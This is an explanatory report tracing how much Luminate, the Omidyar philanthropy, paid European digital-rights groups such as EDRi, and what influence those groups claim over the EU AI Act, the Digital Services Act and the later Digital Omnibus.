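# Luminate's funding of European digital-rights groups that campaigned on the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

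## What is Luminate, and where can its European spending be traced?

Luminate is a philanthropic organisation that Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Pam Omidyar set up in 2018. It funds journalists, campaigners and civil-society groups around the world. In Europe its grantees have included digital-rights groups, which campaign on issues such as privacy, surveillance and free expression online. Some of those groups worked to shape the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers the duties of online platforms, and its AI Act, which covers artificial intelligence. Luminate also has a European team that does policy work, runs campaigns and supports court cases.

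It is hard to establish how much Luminate money went into the campaigns on these laws. Luminate works through several companies, based in two countries, that file different kinds of accounts, and the EU's lobbying register does not count a grant for advocacy as lobbying.

### Founders, sister organisations and companies

Before becoming Luminate, its team spent more than a decade working on governance and citizen engagement inside Omidyar Network, the Omidyars' older philanthropic organisation, according to Luminate Foundation's *Financial Statements* for 2022 and 2023. The statements also note that the American foundation was called GCE Private Foundation until August 2018. The initials appear to be those of the old department, which APC (the Association for Progressive Communications, a network that has received Luminate grants) calls the Governance & Citizen Engagement initiative.

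Omidyar Network continued after the split. Like Luminate and AI Collaborative, it now belongs to The Omidyar Group, the couple's family of separate organisations. The same fortune funds all three, and some of their people overlap. Martin Tisné, who has headed AI Collaborative, was a director of Luminate's main British company until March 2024. But Omidyar Network and AI Collaborative make their own grants, and counting these as Luminate's would overstate what Luminate paid.

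Luminate's grant-maker in the United States is Luminate Foundation, Inc., a Delaware non-profit with an office in Washington. Its money has come from the Pierre M. Omidyar Trust, partly as shares. According to its 2022 tax return, the foundation sold 270,000 donated eBay shares and 320,000 donated PayPal shares for $35.4 million that December. The trust gave nothing in 2023. The foundation has no paid employees, and a related company, Luminate US Services LLC, supplies its staff. Luminate valued all such donated services at $11.4 million in 2023, equal to 40% of the grants the foundation paid that year.

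The British side centres on Luminate Projects Limited, a London company that dates from January 2020. Endole's *Luminate Projects Limited*, a profile drawn from UK company filings, names Pierre Omidyar as one of three people who control it. Its turnover in 2023 was £24.45 million, up 63% on the year before. It had only four employees, so little of that money can have gone on its own payroll. The turnover was about $30 million at the exchange rates of the time, slightly more than the American foundation paid out in grants, so anyone who reads only the American records could miss a great deal.

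### Luminate Strategic Initiatives

Luminate Strategic Initiatives (LSI) is the part of Luminate that works mainly in Europe. Luminate says on its website that it chose the region because Europe has the world's strongest rules for constraining Big Tech, and those rules seem most likely to change how the companies do business. LSI divides its work into policy, litigation, campaigns and media, and "ecosystems and partnerships". It gives grants, including to campaigners. It also builds new institutions where it sees a gap and does some of the work itself, including campaigning.

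LSI wants to stop the kinds of tracking and targeting that artificially amplify harmful and illegal content, and to end the automated promotion of content that is illegal, harmful or against a platform's own terms of service. It also hopes to raise public expectations of Big Tech, and works with European campaigners who can mobilise citizens to support enforcement.

These aims are all about social-media platforms and how they make money. They touch on AI because a recommendation algorithm is a kind of AI system, but they don't mention facial recognition, hiring software or chatbots. AI appears on LSI's page only in the headlines of two news items, one of them about European fears of AI in elections. The LSI charity's legal objects also give AI little space. In the Charity Commission's *Luminate Strategic Initiatives* entry, the official British record, AI appears once, in a parenthesis with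 open data and digital privacy, while privacy, free expression and harmful online material have their own clauses.

Luminate lists nine people on the LSI team: a vice president, a policy director, a litigation director, two litigation advisers, two people for campaigns and media, one for strategic communications and an operations coordinator. Judging by job titles, LSI has more capacity for court cases and publicity than for following a bill through Brussels, but titles are a rough guide and the team may hire consultants.

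Reset, a technology-policy organisation, also needs to be counted separately. In 2023 Ben Scott was both its executive director and LSI's director. InfluenceWatch, a site critical of left-leaning philanthropy, describes Reset as a Luminate project.

### The two laws

The European Commission proposed the DSA on 15 December 2020. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political agreement in April 2022, and the Council gave its final approval on 4 October 2022. The law requires platforms to act on illegal content and explain their moderation decisions. It bans advertising that relies on profiling children or on sensitive data such as religion or sexual orientation. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create for society and offer users a feed that does not depend on profiling. These provisions are very close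 to LSI's aims.

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, a few months after the Digital Services Act. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas like hiring, policing and border control. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties. The AI Act overlaps less with LSI's aims than the Digital Services Act does. The overlap was probably widest in June 2023, when the Parliament voted to put the recommendation systems of very large social-media platforms on the high-risk list, but the final law left them out.

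### What the grant records show

The most accessible source is the online grant database, which Luminate last updated on 10 September 2025. A full entry gives the year, the amount committed in US dollars, the area of work, the geographic focus, the type of funding, its purpose and a short description. The purpose field is meant to distinguish project grants, which pay for a stated activity, from other support such as core grants, which cover an organisation's running costs.

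The database's category field is not a reliable way to find advocacy. One entry from 2023 commits $100,000 to help victims of disinformation campaigns in Syria talk directly to policymakers and technology companies about the need for regulation, which most people would call advocacy, but it is filed under "Other". The entries for European projects, such as an Irish public enquiry into Big Tech, tend to describe a problem with the platforms rather than a particular bill. The amounts listed are commitments, and the database has no field for when the money was paid, which Luminate company sent it, or what share a grantee spent on any one law.

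American tax returns fill some of those gaps. Every private foundation in the United States files a public form each year, the 990-PF, which lists each recipient's name and address, the grant's purpose in brief and the sum paid. A separate list shows money the foundation has approved but not yet paid. Among the Luminate companies, these lists cover only Luminate Foundation, Inc.

Addresses in the grant list can mislead. Access Now appears under Brooklyn, although it has a Brussels office and campaigned on the AI Act, so sorting the list by country would drop it from a European total. In 2023 the foundation divided its grants between "Information Ecosystems" ($8.0 million) and "Participation & Dissent" ($11.7 million), neither of which is a regional heading. APC's profile describes an earlier scheme with "Data & Digital Rights" as one of four areas, so a reader can't trace digital-rights money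 across the years by its label.

American law may also explain why the stated purposes are so vague. A private foundation that spends money trying to influence legislation owes a penalty tax, but it can give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. A core grant to a digital-rights group can therefore legally end up supporting work on the DSA, and the tax return would not show it.

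The foundation's worldwide totals, at least, are clear. The table takes grants paid from the Luminate Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for each year from 2019 to 2023. Luminate posted the 2019 and 2020 returns as files labelled drafts. The audited accounts give the grants awarded from 2020 on.

| Year | Grants awarded | Grants paid | Stage of the two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.8m | $0.8m | Neither proposed |
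| 2020 | $62.1m | $49.0m | DSA proposed (December) |
| 2021 | $39.8m | $38.8m | AI Act proposed (April) |
| 2022 | $35.0m | $34.3m | DSA adopted (October) |
| 2023 | $19.6m | $28.5m | Political agreement on the AI Act (December) |

The two money columns differ because the foundation records an unconditional grant in full when the agreement takes effect, but often pays it over several years. At the end of 2023 it still owed grantees $11.4 million, most of it due in 2024. A grant it awarded during the DSA negotiations could therefore still fund salaries during the final talks on the AI Act.

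The foundation's giving was highest in the year the Commission proposed the DSA and fell every year after that. Many of the recipients are in Africa and Latin America, so these totals don't show a trend in European spending. The five-year sum, about $151 million, is only part of Luminate's giving. According to APC's undated profile, Luminate has supported 348 organisations with over $414 million. That figure probably includes the years inside Omidyar Network, and perhaps investments in for-profit companies, which the profile also mentions.

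The LSI charity's British accounts contain almost none of LSI's spending. Luminate Strategic Initiatives' *Audited Report and Financial Statements* (2024) put its income for that year at $41,645, all of it from Luminate Projects Limited, and its spending at $38,590. The trustees describe a year of setting up governance and making "an initial investigation" into partners to fund. This can't be the full cost of a nine-person team with three litigation staff. According to the same accounts, Luminate's other companies provide LSI's people, offices and administration. The cost of the team, and probably its grants, must therefore be in the books of those companies, most likely Luminate Projects Limited. The charity also came too late to matter much for either law, as it gained charitable status on 12 January 2024, a month after the political agreement on the AI Act.

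A reader can also trace Luminate's spending through its grantees' annual accounts, which record what each group received in its own currency and financial year. The level of detail varies, but where the accounts name funders, the amounts can be checked against Luminate's figures. The accounts are least useful for pooled funds, which combine several donors' money before granting it onward. For instance, a group that received money from the European AI & Society Fund will name the fund, but no one can say which part of the grant came from Luminate.

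### The EU Transparency Register

The European Commission's *Transparency register* page describes the register as a database of organisations that try to influence how EU law is made and EU policy is carried out. Registration is legally voluntary, but according to the EU Transparency Register guidelines, members of the Commission and their private offices may meet only registered lobbyists, and an organisation must register before its staff can speak at public hearings of Parliament committees. The register had more than 17,000 entries by spring 2026, according to *Who really has the EU’s ear?*, which Kergueno (2026) wrote for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU.

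Organisations fill in their own entries in the register. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a training guide from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, warns that sanctions are weak, that some lobbying never reaches the register and that some of the data are implausible. Only the data on Parliament passes and Commission meetings come from the institutions. Until 2025 the list of meetings covered only those with commissioners, their private offices and directors-general, so for this period it leaves out meetings with the less senior officials who worked on both laws.

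The September 2021 change matters most for grants. Since then, non-commercial organisations have declared their total annual budget, while companies and trade associations declare what they spend on lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which run the LobbyFacts database together, object that this invites confusion. If a campaign group has a budget of €1 million and spends €100,000 of it on lobbying over the AI Act, its entry will show €1 million, while a company that spends the same amount on lobbying will show about €100,000. Anyone who compares the two figures will think the campaigners outspent the company ten to one, and the group's entry won't show its real lobbying costs. If Luminate gave that group €50,000 for advocacy, the money would be part of the €1 million.

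Non-commercial bodies must name any large contributor that supplies more than a tenth of their budget, so a Luminate grant can be named in a small group's entry when a grant of the same size would go unnamed in a big group's. LobbyFacts keeps older entries, going back to 2012, that the official site no longer shows. These help only a little here, because the Commission proposed the DSA just nine months before the change and the AI Act just five months before it.

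No register entry for Luminate or LSI has come to light.

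## Which European groups has Luminate paid, and how much?

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of more than 60 organisations, campaigned on both laws, and its Luminate funding has the most complete public record. It recorded about €1.02 million from Luminate in six of the seven years from 2019 to 2025, and Luminate was its largest single donor in 2020 and 2021. At least a dozen other European groups have received Luminate grants, mostly for work on social media and the power of technology companies. Luminate also gave $1 million to a pooled fund for groups working on AI, but announced the grant after the AI Act had passed.

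### Grants to individual groups

Most rows in this table come from Luminate's public grant database. The row for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, comes from the group's *Our finances*, and the row for the European AI & Society Fund comes from the fund's announcement. An empty cell means the detail is unconfirmed. The last column gives the law closest to the grant's subject. This is a judgement, because only the fund's announcement names either law.

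| Grantee | Year | Amount (US$) | Type | Stated purpose | Closest law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTICLE 19 (UK) | 2024 | 1,156,000 | Project, 27 months | Build a global community to press for fair digital markets | General |
| European AI & Society Fund | | 1,000,000 | | Support and train groups working on AI | Both |
| BEUC (EU consumer federation) | | | | | General |
| Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (Germany) | | | Core | Policy proposals on technology, including AI | General |
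| SUPERRR Lab (Germany) | | | Core, 3 years | Research, networks and new narratives about technology | General |
| Systemic Justice | | | Project, 18 months | Map how technology harms marginalised communities in Europe | General |
| Weaving Liberation | | | Project, 2 years | "Decolonise" the European digital-rights field | General |
| Equinox (Belgium) | | | Project | Bring digital rights into racial-justice work | General |
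| VoxPublic (France) | | | Project, 2 years | Coordinate groups to put pressure on social-media companies | DSA |
| DeGoedeZaak (Netherlands) | | | Project, 2 years | Bring together groups affected by platform harms | DSA |
| Hope and Courage Collective (Ireland) | | | Project, 2 years | Connect groups working on the far right and online hate | DSA |
| Uplift (Ireland) | | | | Hold a public enquiry into Big Tech | General |
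| Tech & Society Summit (Brussels) | | | Project | One-day meeting with European policymakers | General |
| The Signals Network | | | | Launch a European project for technology whistleblowers | General |
| Bits of Freedom (Netherlands) | 2023 | | Project | Take Big Tech to court, with two partners | General |

ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, has the largest confirmed grant. It averages about $514,000 a year, more than EDRi recorded from Luminate in any year for which there is a figure. Very little of it can have funded campaigns on the AI Act or the DSA, because negotiators had settled the text of both laws before 2024 and the project aims to amplify voices from Latin America, Africa and Asia. The project's subject is also closer to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

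Some groups with a presence in Europe have received Luminate money for work elsewhere. Luminate has funded an ARTICLE 19 programme in Mexico and a project on content moderation in Argentina that Access Now ran jointly with Observacom. Because Access Now campaigned on the AI Act, a reader who sees its name on a list of Luminate grantees could easily mistake the Argentina grant for AI Act funding.

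Each of the three grants marked "DSA" pays an organisation to bring together digital-rights groups and groups from other fields within one country, and to build opposition to what social-media companies do. Luminate says VoxPublic's network is meant to question the companies' business model and their handling of discrimination, hate speech and disinformation. Luminate expected DeGoedeZaak to start by bringing diverse groups together to agree on visions and strategies, with Bits of Freedom as one of its partners. This work could help with enforcing the DSA, since regulators are more likely to act when the public is paying attention, but it is quite different from drafting amendments in Brussels.

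Core grants could have paid for work on either law. Luminate gave general support to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank whose topics included AI, surveillance and disinformation in political campaigns. SUPERRR Lab's grant was unrestricted, but Luminate recorded which parts of the work interested LSI most. These included opening the debate about technology to the people it affects most and replacing talk of innovation with talk of "sustainability, equity and inclusion". A grantee that hopes for a renewal has some reason to take those preferences into account, even if the grant is unrestricted.

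BEUC represents 46 consumer organisations from 32 countries before the EU institutions, so lobbying on EU law is a large part of its job. Luminate lists it twice, which suggests two grants, but both descriptions cover only what BEUC is and don't specify which laws the money was meant for.

The summit grant probably went to EDRi. EDRi paid part of the costs of the summit, which 41 non-profit organisations hosted in October 2024, and counts it among its two main events of that year. The grant also appears about where EDRi's name would fall in Luminate's alphabetical list. If EDRi was the recipient, the Luminate total in EDRi's 2024 accounts may already include the grant, so adding the two could count it twice.

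Kindora's *Luminate Foundation Inc*, a second-hand profile of the American foundation, lists $650,000 in 2023 for Privacy International, a London group in the EDRi network. The stated purpose is raising awareness of technologies that put privacy at risk. That could cover work on parts of the AI Act, such as its rules on facial recognition, but it could equally cover many other subjects.

### EDRi's accounts

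Luminate was a new donor to EDRi in 2019, according to EDRi's *Annual Report 2019* (2020). The figures in the table come from that report and later ones, and are rounded to the nearest euro. "The fund" is the European AI & Society Fund, and "companies" covers all corporate donations.

| Year | From Luminate | Share of income | From the fund | From companies | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
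| 2019 | €121,203 | 13.1% | €0 | €85,037 | €926,099 |
| 2020 | €222,294 | 19.6% | €0 | €94,888 | €1,131,657 |
| 2021 | €281,544 | 20.5% | €19,979 | €165,728 | €1,370,718 |
| 2022 | €201,987 | 10.8% | €83,412 | €116,743 | €1,874,099 |
| 2023 | | | | | over €2 million |
| 2024 | €118,241 | 5.5% | €116,390 | €105,482 | €2,148,620 |
| 2025 | €71,305 | 2.9% | €128,434 | €416,869 | €2,467,057 |

The 2020 figures are from before the audit. Luminate's figure for 2023 is missing, which matters because negotiators spent much of that year on the final text of the AI Act. Luminate gave about €202,000 and €118,000 in the years on either side, so an amount in that range is a reasonable guess for 2023.

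EDRi's reports for 2022, 2024 and 2025 list donors' names in one column and sums in another, so a sum could be matched to the wrong donor. The columns do match in order. Each year has as many sums as names, and the sums add up to EDRi's stated total for foundation grants. EDRi also recorded €6,768 from the SHARE Foundation in 2021, when it listed names and sums together, and the same amount appears in SHARE's position in the 2022 and 2024 lists.

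Luminate's funding mattered most to EDRi in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act and the Parliament and the Council were working on the DSA. Luminate provided a fifth of EDRi's funding that year, more than two Open Society bodies combined. Its team grew from 11 people to 16. EDRi ran one campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, a central dispute over the AI Act, and another on the DSA and the Digital Markets Act.

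EDRi's accounts don't give the type or purpose of the Luminate grants, so they don't show how much of the money went into those campaigns. In 2021 EDRi spent 36% of its budget on advocacy and 21% on campaigns and communications. If it spent Luminate's money in the same proportions, about €101,000 went to advocacy and €59,000 to campaigns and communications, across every subject it covered. The real split could be quite different if Luminate restricted some of the money to a specific project.

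By 2025 Luminate's share of EDRi's income had fallen to 2.9%. Luminate had cut its annual contribution by three quarters since 2021, while EDRi's income had grown by 80%. So the claim that EDRi depends on Luminate would have been fairly strong in 2021 but is weak now. EDRi still depends on foundations as a group. Twenty of them supplied nearly 82% of its income in 2024, and 16 supplied 72% in 2025.

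EDRi labels the money in these accounts "Luminate / The Omidyar Group", which could include other Omidyar money. In 2024, at least, EDRi listed two sister organisations separately, Omidyar Network (€43,440.09) and AI Collaborative (€20,000). Luminate's €118,240.73 was 5.5% of EDRi's income that year. Adding the two sister organisations brings the total from the Omidyars' fortune to €181,680.82, or about 8.5%. Neither sister organisation appears in the donor lists for 2019 to 2022 or for 2025.

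Luminate gave EDRi more than companies did in every year on record until 2025. The corporate donors included firms with a direct interest in EU technology law. In 2021, Apple and Microsoft gave €15,000 each, Twitter gave €10,000, and the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo gave about €64,000. Apple gave another €27,500 in 2022 and €30,000 in 2024.

 

The pattern changed in 2025. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records €250,000 from Vodafone Germany alone, three and a half times Luminate's contribution. EDRi's *Funding* limits a single corporate donation to 7.5% of the previous year's income, or about €161,000. Vodafone Germany's total is well above that, though it may combine several donations.

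### Three sums in a directory

Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory of technology projects, gives larger round numbers. Its page *European Digital Rights (EDRi)* lists one Luminate grant, $550,000 in 2019. EDRi recorded only €121,203 (about $136,000) from Luminate that year, so the directory's figure can't be a payment for 2019 alone. It is more likely a commitment over several years, listed under the first. But EDRi had recorded €625,000 from Luminate by the end of 2021, more than $550,000 at any exchange rate of the period, so Luminate probably made at least one further grant.

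The Civic Tech Field Guide directory's entry *Digital Freedom Fund (DFF)* lists $1 million from Luminate in 2017 and another $1 million in 2021. The Digital Freedom Fund is an Amsterdam organisation that supports court cases on digital rights in Europe. The directory is the only source for both sums. Luminate did not exist under that name in 2017, so the first grant, if the figure is right, presumably came from its predecessor team inside Omidyar Network. Each grant may have covered several years. Because the fund supports litigation, even a confirmed $2 million would be weak evidence that Luminate paid for campaigns for new laws.

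### The $1 million grant to the European AI & Society Fund

This pooled fund, then called the European AI Fund, announced its launch in September 2020 with seven supporters, including Luminate, Mozilla and Open Society Foundations (European AI Fund, 2020). Swee Leng Harris, a principal at Luminate, co-chaired its board. The European AI Fund's *Annual Report* (2021) still lists Luminate among the fund's ten supporters. The size of these early contributions is unconfirmed, as is whether Luminate paid in every later year.

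The European AI & Society Fund's grants are meant to help civil-society groups build up their policy and advocacy work on AI. The Network of European Foundations hosts the fund, and the partner foundations make up its steering committee. The first round gave €1.55 million to 16 organisations, including EDRi, according to the King Baudouin Foundation, another partner. By the end of 2023, the partners had contributed over €7.5 million, according to the fund's *Annual report 2023* (2024). In 2023, the fund supported 38 organisations with €1.8 million.

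Some of this money went directly to work on the AI Act. During the later negotiations, the fund gave the Centre for Democracy and Technology an additional grant to help civil-society groups reach the Council. The grant paid for a roundtable, hosted by the Spanish presidency, where the groups could put their case to member states. This is a clearer link to the Act than anything in Luminate's own grant descriptions, but the money came from the pooled fund, and Luminate's share of it is unknown.

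The $1 million came later. The European AI & Society Fund's *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work* is undated, but it treats the AI Act as law and refers to the start of a new EU political cycle, which suggests the second half of 2024 or soon after. It also mentions two open calls for a new €4 million programme. AlphaGamma, a site that reposts funding opportunities, listed a call from the fund for AI accountability grants that closed on 6 January 2025. If that was one of the two calls, late 2024 is the most likely date.

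The grant was meant to help the fund support more organisations, build their skills and amplify the voices of the communities most at risk from AI. Another aim, according to the announcement, was to make the AI Act, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act deliver accountability. Such funding can affect how regulators apply the laws, but it came too late to affect their original text.

Guillermo Beltrà, LSI's policy director, welcomed the grant on Luminate's behalf. He had co-chaired the fund's steering committee while working for Open Society Foundations, and still held both posts when the fund published its 2023 report. The donor and recipient therefore knew each other well, which is common in a field this small.

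### Pooled money and double counting

EDRi received €116,389.81 from the European AI & Society Fund in 2024. There is no sound way to work out how much of this, if any, was Luminate's. By the end of that year 17 foundations supported the fund, according to its *Our impact in 2024*, and EDRi's money may have come from contributions that arrived before Luminate's $1 million.

If Luminate had supplied a fifth of the pool, its notional share of EDRi's grant would be about €23,000, or 1.1% of EDRi's income in 2024, so the direct grants would still matter more. The one-fifth share is only an illustration, and any other fraction would also be invented.

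A bigger risk is counting the same money twice, which may happen if a list of Luminate's spending includes both its $1 million to the fund and the fund's payments to EDRi. Counting the $1 million as a grant to the fund, and leaving the fund's own grants out of Luminate's total, avoids this. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* shows that AI Collaborative is also a partner in the fund, so any total for the Omidyars carries the same risk.

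Luminate also takes part in another funding pool, the NetGain Partnership, a group of foundations concerned with the harms of Big Tech. The partnership gave EDRi €17,964 in 2021 and €6,115 in 2022. EDRi also recorded €156,000 in 2024 and €240,000 in 2025 from the fund's host, the Network of European Foundations, on a separate line from the fund. The host's name alone doesn't show which foundations supplied that money.

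Grantees also pass money on. EDRi's grants to its members and partners came to €132,000 in 2022, €53,000 in 2023, €85,300 in 2024 and over €200,000 in 2025. The Austrian group epicenter.works lists €7,000 from EDRi and €5,075.91 from the Digital Freedom Fund in its *Transparency Report 2023*. If Luminate had given EDRi a core grant that year, some of it could have gone to epicenter.works, and adding the two groups' incomes would count that money twice. EDRi names other foundations as the source of its 2025 grants for platform accountability and secure communications. It says that its own unrestricted money paid only for a third kind of grant, which helped organisations with running costs and internal development.

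The recipient named in Luminate's database may not be the organisation that legally received the money. Weaving Liberation, which is listed separately in the database, grew out of work that the Digital Freedom Fund and EDRi began together in 2019. The Ford Foundation's *Core support to Weaving Liberation* lists the Digital Freedom Fund as the legal recipient of a $200,000 grant made for Weaving Liberation in March 2025. Luminate's grant may also have gone through the Digital Freedom Fund, in which case it would appear in the Fund's accounts under a different name from the one in Luminate's list.

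## What influence on the AI Act and the DSA do these groups claim?

EDRi says its campaigning led the Commission to include a list of banned uses in the AI Act, and that it improved the Parliament's versions of both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The first claim is plausible, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from EDRi. The campaigners got much less than they wanted on policing and migration in the final AI Act. Their clearest success came after the DSA was in force, when LinkedIn changed its advertising tools following a complaint.

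Most of the evidence below is only about whether the groups changed the laws. Even strong evidence that they did would not show whether Luminate's money made the work possible or whether Luminate chose what the groups asked for.

EDRi also has a reason to claim credit. According to its 2021 report, it started a monitoring system that year, partly to demonstrate its impact to donors. But EDRi admits defeats in its reports too, which makes the victories it claims somewhat easier to believe.

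### The bans in the Commission's proposal

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the law forbids. EDRi says the article was included in the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 as a "direct result" of EDRi's advocacy and coalition-building. In January 2021, 62 groups had signed an open letter asking for "red lines", uses of AI that the law should ban outright. In April, 56 signed a second letter asking for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, such as scanning the faces of everyone in a public square.

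The second letter came at most three weeks before the proposal, so the January letter and earlier lobbying are more likely to have influenced it. The best-known joint statement, with about 115 signatories, came out in November 2021, after the proposal, so it could only influence the Parliament and the Council.

EDRi's *From ‘trustworthy AI’ to curtailing harmful uses* gives the evidence for the claim that campaigners secured the AI Act's bans. The Commission's earlier White Paper on AI had proposed risk-based rules but no list of bans, so something later changed the Commission's position. A member of the private office of Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for digital policy, said of the campaigners' impact, "I would not have imagined this a year ago". EDRi adds that several Commission staff said, in public and in private, that Article 5, which contains the bans, would not exist without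 civil-society campaigning. This would be strong evidence if EDRi named the staff, but it doesn't, so a reader can't check who they were or whether they worked on the text. Officials may also flatter campaigners they have to deal with.

EDRi also points out that the proposal shares some of its wording, including "publicly accessible spaces". This is weak evidence of influence, because the EU's 2016 data-protection law already refers to monitoring a "publicly accessible area".

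Others also wanted bans. A letter from 116 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) called for red lines, but it explicitly supported the campaigners' letter, so it may be part of their influence rather than a rival explanation. The EU's data-protection authorities called for a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces, in an opinion to which EDRi says it contributed. That opinion responded to the Commission's proposal, so it can't explain why the proposal included Article 5, but it did give the Parliament an independent reason to go further.

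EDRi overstates what it won at this stage. It says Article 5 included a ban on biometric mass surveillance, but the Commission's proposal banned only live identification by police, with exceptions. In the November statement, which Amnesty International (2021) also published, the groups were still asking lawmakers to extend the ban to all users and to searches of recorded footage.

### Reclaim Your Face

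EDRi's most visible campaign on the AI Act was Reclaim Your Face, which began in 2020 and called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The coalition grew from 12 organisations in eight countries in December 2020 to 65 in 18 countries a year later. Its main action was a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign. The petition closed in 2022 with just over 78,000 signatures.

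EDRi argues that the petition still mattered because, by registering it, the Commission publicly accepted that the EU had the power to act on the subject. But the test for registration is easy to pass, since the Commission mainly has to check that a petition does not fall clearly outside its powers.

The campaign did better with politicians. Early in 2021 an amendment calling for a ban won 280 votes in the 705-member Parliament. That October a majority backed a call to stop biometric mass surveillance by police, in a non-binding report on AI and criminal law. EDRi had led 42 organisations in lobbying for that report. According to EDRi's report for 2022, Renew, the Parliament's liberal group, said that campaigners had helped to secure a "change of mood" on facial recognition. This counts for more than praise from a close ally would, because Renew was a centrist group whose votes could decide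 the matter.

### What the Parliament took up, and what survived

EDRi claims three improvements in the 2022 draft report from the Parliament's two lead committees: a ban on predictive policing, duties on "users" of high-risk systems, and better rules for updating the high-risk list. "Users" meant the organisations that run a system, such as employers or police forces, not the people it affects.

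The timing is consistent with the campaign having influenced the draft report. When the November 2021 statement came out, Sarah Chander of EDRi told Computer Weekly that the Act needed, at a minimum, a ban on predictive policing and impact assessments by the organisations using AI. The draft report followed the next spring. In a joint reaction, Fair Trials, a criminal-justice group in the coalition, welcomed some of the changes and said much work remained (Fair Trials, 2022). This does not prove that the MEPs in charge would have left the provisions out without the campaign, and a draft report is only a starting point for negotiation.

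The final law is a harder test of the coalition's influence. The table compares the law with the coalition's main demands, taken from the November statement, Chander's list and EDRi's collection of proposed amendments, *The EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*.

| Demand | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban social scoring by companies as well as governments | Ban for public authorities only | Ban for both |
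| Ban remote biometric identification in public, live or from recordings, by anyone | Ban on live police use, with exceptions | Ban on live police use, with exceptions; conditions for police use of recordings |
| Ban predictive policing | No ban | Ban on predictions about individuals that rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Ban emotion recognition, except to assist disabled people | No ban | Ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
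| Make organisations that use high-risk AI assess its effect on rights | No such duty | Duty for public bodies and some companies |
| Make AI systems accessible to disabled people | Voluntary | Duty for high-risk systems |

The campaigners got at least part of what they wanted in five of the six rows. They did worst on facial recognition, the subject of their biggest campaign. The Parliament voted for a full ban on live use in June 2023, but member states, which run the police, secured exceptions in the final negotiations. Liberties, a civil-liberties network, warned that governments could use the Act to legitimise police facial recognition through national laws, and that police could skip the impact assessment in urgent cases.

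The coalition also lost on migration. In July 2023 it had asked negotiators to limit surveillance by migration authorities (Amnesty International, 2023). EDRi's *Annual Report 2024* says the final Act set a "dangerous precedent" for the use of surveillance technology against migrants, and calls the biometric bans "full of loopholes". The coalition concluded that the Act had "many missed opportunities" (AlgorithmWatch, 2024), although Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) credits the Act with meeting the demand on accessibility for high-risk systems.

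The bans have had some practical effect despite the exceptions. Czech police turned off facial-recognition cameras at Prague airport after years of criticism from Iuridicum Remedium, an EDRi member. EDRi attributes the shutdown to the AI Act and says the Czech data-protection office confirmed the criticism was legitimate.

### The Digital Services Act and the LinkedIn complaint

EDRi says it shaped or inspired at least 66 amendments in the Parliament's lead committee on the DSA. It doesn't explain how it counted them or say how many passed. EDRi published a guide to 2,297 of the changes MEPs proposed, so 66 would be a small share.

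EDRi's work on advertising is easier to follow. It helped to bring together 19 MEPs in a Tracking-free Ads Coalition, which wanted to end advertising based on tracking people's behaviour. The committee's vote in December 2021 disappointed EDRi, but in January 2022 the full Parliament voted to restrict the use of sensitive personal data for targeting. The final law kept a version of that restriction but did not end surveillance advertising, so the campaigners again won a narrower rule than they had asked for.

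That rule made the LinkedIn case possible. EDRi, its members Bits of Freedom and Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, and the campaign group Global Witness complained to the Commission that LinkedIn let advertisers target people using sensitive data such as sexuality, political opinions and race. They supplied evidence that this broke the DSA. The Commission then sent LinkedIn a formal request for information, which could have led to infringement proceedings. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped the practice.

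The complaint about LinkedIn is much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between an open letter and a bill, because it named one company and one practice, the regulator followed it up, and the company changed that practice. However, this account comes from EDRi, and LinkedIn may have had other reasons to act. EDRi also says the result fell short of the systematic change needed to curb surveillance advertising.

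The European AI & Society Fund's *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (2024) similarly cites the DSA as proof that civil society can have a "tangible impact" on how a law works in practice. The fund pays for such work and so has an interest in making this claim, but the LinkedIn case supports it.

### The Digital Omnibus

Influence on a law may not last if lawmakers reopen it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the AI Act along with EU rules on data protection, cookies and data sharing. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, the package is meant to cut companies' compliance costs.

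The campaigners opposed the package from the start. EDRi joined 470 organisations in a letter against deregulation more generally, and after a draft of the package leaked, it mobilised over 130 groups to ask the Commission to leave the core protections alone. With other campaign groups, it put up posters and sent billboard trucks to the Commission's headquarters. EDRi concedes that the package came out "with only minor improvements".

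The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the AI part on 7 May 2026. In *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), EDRi urged both to reject it. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

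The main change postpones the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The rules lawmakers postponed include the duties on organisations that use high-risk AI, which EDRi had counted among its gains in 2022. Naranjo and Day (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, also object to weaker requirements on AI literacy and wider permission to use sensitive data when checking systems for bias.

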